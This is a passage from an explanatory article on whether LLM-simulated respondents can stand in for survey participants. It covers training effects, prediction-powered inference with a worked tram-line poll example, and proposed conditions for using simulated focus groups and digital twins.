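The benefit of training depends on what the researcher needs. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered test, found that training helped models rank questions by how much people disagreed (with correlations of 0.44 and 0.43 for the two trained models) but not by average answer. The largest errors were on questions whose answers depend on where a person lives, such as whether people know their neighbours by name.

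Training can also do harm. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which used World Values Survey answers from 12 countries, reports that training erased variation between cultures. One possible reason is that some of its models learned from rewards. A model rewarded for matching one real person's answer earns the most by always giving the majority answer, as the Pew figures on AI in daily life showed. If the majority says yes in every country, the differences between countries disappear too. Training on whole distributions, as Suh and colleagues did, avoids this incentive.

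### Correcting with a small human sample

All the methods described so far leave an error of unknown size on a new question. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to measure that error and subtract it. It needs answers to the question from a random sample of real people, the model's prediction for each of them, and its predictions for a much larger set of people from the same population for whom only profiles are available.

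Let $Y_i$ be the real answers of the $n$ people interviewed, $f_i$ the predictions for those people, and $\tilde f_j$ the predictions for the $N$ others. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose a city wants to know how many residents support a new tram line. The model predicts that 72% of 10,000 residents support it. The city also interviews 200 people, of whom 58% are in favour, but the model predicts 70% for the same 200. The model's prediction is 12 points too high for this group, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 12 = 60%.

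The margin of error depends on how often the model is wrong about individuals. Say it predicted yes for 32 people who said no, and no for 8 who said yes. The variance of these errors is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{0.186}{200} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00095$$

That gives a margin of error of about 6.0 points, compared with 6.8 for the 200 interviews alone. Getting the same margin without the model would take about 257 interviews.

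If the model had been wrong about 80 of the 200 people instead of 40, with the same 12-point bias, the margin would have been 8.7 points, worse than ignoring the model. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the predictions by a number $\lambda$, which the researcher estimates from the data and which falls towards zero when the model is uninformative:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)$$

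With the best $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, the estimate from 200 interviews plus predictions is as precise as one from about $200/(1-\rho^2)$ interviews alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and the real answers. In the tram example $\rho$ is 0.59, so the 200 interviews would be equivalent to just over 300. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20, which would make 200 interviews equivalent to only 208, so for questions like theirs it would be simpler to interview eight more people.

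The method corrects the average and gives a valid margin of error even if the model is biased. A researcher can apply it to each answer option to correct the whole distribution, or to each group to correct the differences between groups. Each group needs its own interviews, and a correction based on ten members of a minority is nearly as uncertain as a poll of ten people. The method doesn't make any simulated person more realistic, and it fails if the people interviewed aren't representative.

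The interviews must also be separate from the data used to train the model or choose the prompt. Otherwise the model's errors on the people interviewed will look smaller than its errors on other people. For example, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) trains a model on survey answers and keeps the survey waves used for evaluation out of the training data.

### Conditions for acceptable use

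No correction makes simulated answers suitable for every purpose. In *Fake Plastic Voters* (2026), Claudio Novelli and colleagues propose rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Novelli told Karpas that a party should first ask what the group is for. If the aim is to understand how voters make sense of politics, the party shouldn't use a simulation, because it lacks the silences, embarrassment and body language of a real conversation. If the aim is to choose between messages or positions, the party should also consider how serious and reversible the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones.

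Novelli ranks a chatbot with an invented persona as the least accurate kind of simulation and digital twins as the most accurate. He prefers an intermediate option, a simulated population that matches the real one's statistics without copying individuals, because twins raise legal problems and take more computing. His preference is sensible on privacy grounds, but the type of simulation is a poor guide to its accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins given hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than personas given only a list of demographics, and a simulated population can match the census perfectly while its answers are far too uniform. A party would need to measure how closely the simulation matches real people on questions like the one it wants to ask.

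Such a test should use real answers that nobody relied on when choosing the model or prompt, and preferably ones that can't have been in the model's training data. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* includes 452 questions asked after its models' training data ended. Using such questions is safer than asking a model whether it remembers the results. Huang and Lee asked their three models, and all three answered no, but they note that the training data could still have included individual respondents' answers.

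The simulation should also do better than a prompt with no persona and, when it simulates groups, better than using the population's average answer for every group. Meister and colleagues recommend checking results separately for each group, and Lutz and colleagues ask researchers to document and justify the wording of their personas.

A simulation can still be useful to someone who has enough real answers to run these tests, because one test can cover many later questions. For example, a company could check its simulated shoppers on 20 products and then use them to screen 200 new ones. This works only while the new products resemble the old ones, so the company should still interview people about the few it might launch. Suh and colleagues suggest similarly limited uses, such as piloting a questionnaire or deciding which groups a survey should oversample. Jang and colleagues say that simulated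 people shouldn't replace real survey data in policy decisions.

Accuracy tests don't address every concern. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that politicians will use AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeat it to the public. Voters might believe that a simulated majority is real, and some might change their views to match it.
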